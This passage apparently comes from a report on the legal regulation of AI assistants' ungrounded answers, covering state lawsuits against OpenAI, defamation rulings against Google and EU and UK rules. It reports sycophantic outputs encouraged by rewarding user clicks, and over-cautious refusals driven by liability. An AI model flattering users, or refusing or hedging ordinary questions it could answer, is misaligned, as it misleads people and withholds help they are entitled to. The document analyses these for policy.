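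The FTC has retreated from one attempt to regulate AI output itself. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote customer reviews containing details unrelated to what the user had typed. In December 2025 it set aside the resulting order, citing the Trump administration's plan for AI.

### The states and OpenAI

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws, and several have sued OpenAI. Florida's case is the most relevant to grounding, because the state argues that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable when it isn't. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a large farm, fix cars and manage people's health. It objects that the advertisements "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong".

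Florida's evidence includes invented court cases, bad tax advice and a medical study in which two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. The complaint also relies on weaker evidence, the 45% figure from the BBC and EBU study. That figure combines four assistants, counts serious sourcing problems as well as factual errors, and comes from versions tested a year before the complaint.

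Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to declare its marketing and distribution a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Even if the state wins, OpenAI might only have to advertise more carefully or give clearer warnings, and a general warning wouldn't show users which claims lack support.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that at least eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing, but much of their case concerns harm to teenagers. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to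 Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

State officials have also objected to how companies train their models. On 9 December 2025, 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that giving RLHF too much influence, for instance by rewarding thumbs-up clicks, can make models more sycophantic. They also warned that the resulting outputs may break state laws on defective products and deceptive practices.

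The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user. This covers many ungrounded answers, including true ones whose citations mislead the reader about the evidence. But the letter is a warning, not a court order, and it sets no limit on how many such answers a company may give.

The letter made 16 demands and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. They included testing models before release, publishing the results and recalling products that can't be fixed. Another was to train everyone who provides feedback for RLHF to recognise sycophantic and delusional outputs. A company could train hired raters, but not the millions of users whose clicks OpenAI has used as feedback. To meet the demand, it might have to give user clicks less weight, which would improve grounding more than training the raters would.

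### Who can sue over a wrong answer?

People harmed by an answer can also go to court themselves. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares. The chatbot said that Moffatt could apply for the discount after travelling, but linked to a page that said the opposite. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

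The Air Canada case was easier than most because the airline was describing its own fares to its own customer, who could show exactly how much money the mistake had cost. A general assistant usually describes other people's products or research, and its user may have no record to prove the loss.

Defamation law protects the people an answer is about. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the state had never sued the company. According to the company's complaint, Google's overview cited several sources for the claim, but none of them contained it.

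American courts have not settled how far AI companies are liable for false claims their systems make about people. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, Mark Walters, while summarising a lawsuit for a journalist. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and partly on the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. But in July 2026, Google failed to win dismissal of a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision lets the case proceed but doesn't settle whether Google is liable.

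The German judgment against Google, dated 28 May 2026, goes furthest. Two Munich publishers sued after AI Overviews linked them to subscription traps and other fraudulent schemes. They complained to Google on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar overview. The court found that some of the claims did not appear in any of the cited pages, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

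The court held Google directly liable partly because of this lack of support. When a false claim appears only in the AI overview and not on a linked page, the victim has no other publisher to sue. The headnotes to the official text, LG München I (2026), describe AI overviews as the search company's own content, not mere search results.

*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that an AI overview is a self-contained statement and gives readers no sign that it may be unreliable. Pew's finding that people rarely open the cited sources supports the court on this point. If other courts agree, companies can't escape liability for unsupported claims just by adding links.

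The ruling is only a preliminary injunction against specific claims about two companies, and Google said it would appeal. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, roughly what Google earned from search every minute in 2022. An earlier case in Frankfurt failed because the court found that the overview, read in full, wasn't false, although the court accepted that Google could be liable in principle. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the Munich ruling alongside a Berlin decision from days later, and treats responsibility as an open question.

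The EU is also changing its rules on defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases can presume that the product was defective. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as property damage and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as Moffatt's.

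It is unclear whether the EU's new product liability directive covers a bad AI answer, because the directive counts software as a product but doesn't count information as one. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. An AI company could argue that its answers are also information, but a claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced them.

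The table applies these kinds of claim to the smoother answer, which said the herbal extract was safe to take every night although the trial hadn't shown that.

| Claim | Who can sue | Would it cover the answer about the extract? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Someone who reasonably relied on the answer and suffered a loss | Possibly, if the company owed the user a duty of care |
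| Defamation | A person or company harmed by a false statement about them | No, because it flatters the product |
| EU product liability | A person who suffered injury or other covered damage | Possibly, if the extract injured the user and the court treated the answer as part of the software |

Someone who took the extract and slept no better would probably have no claim worth bringing under any of them. Defamation law also creates an uneven incentive, because the extract's maker might have sued if the assistant had invented a danger, but an invented benefit harms no one's reputation. A company worried only about defamation could make its assistant more favorable to products without making it any more faithful to the evidence.

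### Rules for AI products and search engines

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and can cover a system with a manipulative effect that the company didn't intend. A persistent pattern of false medical reassurance might meet the test, but an ordinary unsupported sentence about sleep hardly would.

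The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, a rule due to apply from 2 August 2026. That doesn't help a reader who knows the answer comes from AI but doesn't know which of its sentences are supported. The Munich judges held that the Act doesn't replace ordinary civil claims, so people harmed by an answer can still sue.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that merely store or pass on other people's content. Google claimed this protection in Munich and lost, because its own system had generated the text. The Act also requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google, to assess risks to public health and elections, pay for independent annual audits and give approved researchers access to data. Auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties, but the Act sets no minimum for citation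 precision or recall.

Britain has approached the problem through competition law. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special status that lets the regulator impose rules on Google's search business. In January 2026, it proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and to take practical steps to attribute publishers' content properly in AI results.

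The proposal is meant mainly to give publishers fairer terms. Attribution can help readers check an answer, but a link can credit a publisher without supporting the sentence beside it. On Search Arena, voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so a rule that only increased the number of links could make ungrounded answers more attractive. To improve grounding, the regulator would also have to check whether the linked page contains the claim.

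### Publishing what companies measure

Since users rarely check sources, regulators could require companies to measure grounding and publish the results. The most detailed proposals of this kind concern sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), whose contributors include former technologists at the FTC and the US Justice Department, examined OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. It noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on a release, or let outsiders verify its fixes. It suggested asking, among other things, who had authorised the update, what score it needed for release and what it scored.

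Three months later, Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) proposed 17 measures. They include:

- separating decisions about safety from decisions about revenue
- linking staff and executives' performance measures to safety as well as growth
- allowing independent audits that government agencies can review
- checking training data for rewards for agreement or flattery
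- publishing safety test results before each release

The attorneys general seem to have drawn on this list. Nine of the 16 demands in their letter closely match its proposals, some almost word for word.

Georgetown doubts that companies will adopt such measures unprompted, because the measures may conflict with how they make money. This is plausible for expensive measures, such as giving up a popular model, but less convincing for cheap ones, since OpenAI had already promised in May 2025 to let behavioural problems block a launch. Without published results, however, outsiders can't tell how strictly a company keeps such a promise.

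The measures address sycophancy and don't cover whether citations support an answer, but most could be adapted to do so. A company could report how many claims lacked support in the old and new versions of its assistant, along with the A/B results that led it to choose between them. Suppose a new version raised return visits by 0.5% and the share of unsupported claims from 11% to 13%. If the company released that version anyway, the report would be direct evidence that it had put user preference ahead of grounding. Current audits can't provide that evidence because they cover only the versions that companies release.

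A legal limit on unsupported content would be hard to write because auditors measure groundedness differently. In audits of Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues put the unsupported share at 11%, Oumi at 33%, and Agnoli and colleagues at 43%. Under a 20% limit, Google would pass the first audit and fail the other two.

A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing versions of the same assistant on the same test, instead of setting one limit for everyone. It would have to keep the questions secret and change some regularly so that companies couldn't train on them. Auditors would also need copies of the cited pages as they were when the assistant answered, and would have to check whether the answers were still useful.

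Independent researchers could find problems that an official test misses, but they would need access to realistic questions. Real conversations contain private information, so a company might let approved researchers work with anonymised samples on its own systems. The attorneys general also want outside researchers to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Otherwise, a company could block unfavourable studies.

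The burden on small companies depends on what a rule requires. Paying experts to check a sample of 1,000 answers might cost about $5,000, which most companies could afford. Annual audits, legal advice and secure access for researchers would cost far more, and large companies could spread that expense over many more users. A regulator could apply the full requirements only above a certain number of users, as the Digital Services Act does. But that threshold would miss specialised tools used by a few thousand doctors or lawyers, and mistakes in those tools may matter more.

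### Over-cautious answers

Liability could also make assistants refuse or hedge too much. Suppose answering a health question is worth $1 to the user and earns the company one cent, and a harmful mistake costs the user $10,000. Answering does more good than harm if the chance of such a mistake is below about 1 in 10,000. But if the company had to pay for every mistake, it would stop answering once the chance exceeded 1 in a million, because it receives so little of the benefit.

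In practice, many victims never sue. The table shows how this changes the highest risk at which answering still pays.

| Share of harmful mistakes the company pays for | Highest risk at which it would answer |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Liability law could make a company too cautious about some questions and too careless about others. Businesses are likely to notice false claims about themselves, so the threat of defamation suits could lead an assistant to avoid even well-supported criticism of them. People harmed by an unsupported medical claim may never learn what went wrong, and so may never sue. Liability is therefore much weaker in practice than it was in the market experiments where it worked well.

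Courts could reduce over-caution by considering what a company did to prevent an AI's mistake. If a company could defend itself by showing that it had checked the answer against its sources, it would have a reason to check a doubtful claim instead of refusing to answer. This defense would suit negligence cases best, since EU product liability doesn't depend on carelessness.

### Free speech and federal resistance

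In the United States, companies can also invoke the First Amendment. The government can punish false advertising, but it has much less power to decide what people may say about science or politics. One chatbot maker has argued that AI output is protected as "pure speech", according to *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says*. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to accept that a chatbot's output is speech. The Munich court instead treated Google's overviews mainly as commercial activity.

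A rule about grounding might be easier to defend than a rule about truth. An auditor can check whether a cited page contains a claim without deciding whether the claim is correct, so the government wouldn't have to take sides in a scientific dispute. Courts can still block mandatory reports. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle content such as hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to publish the results of a defined citation test would be more factual, but companies might challenge that too.

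The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* presents the attorneys general's letter, made public that week, as a response to the order. A month earlier, 36 attorneys general had asked Congress not to suspend state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

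Federal resistance matters less for the lawsuits against OpenAI, because they rely on consumer protection laws that apply to every kind of business. It is a greater threat to the measures that would address grounding most directly. A state would probably need a new law aimed at AI to require audits of citation accuracy or make companies publish their A/B tests.
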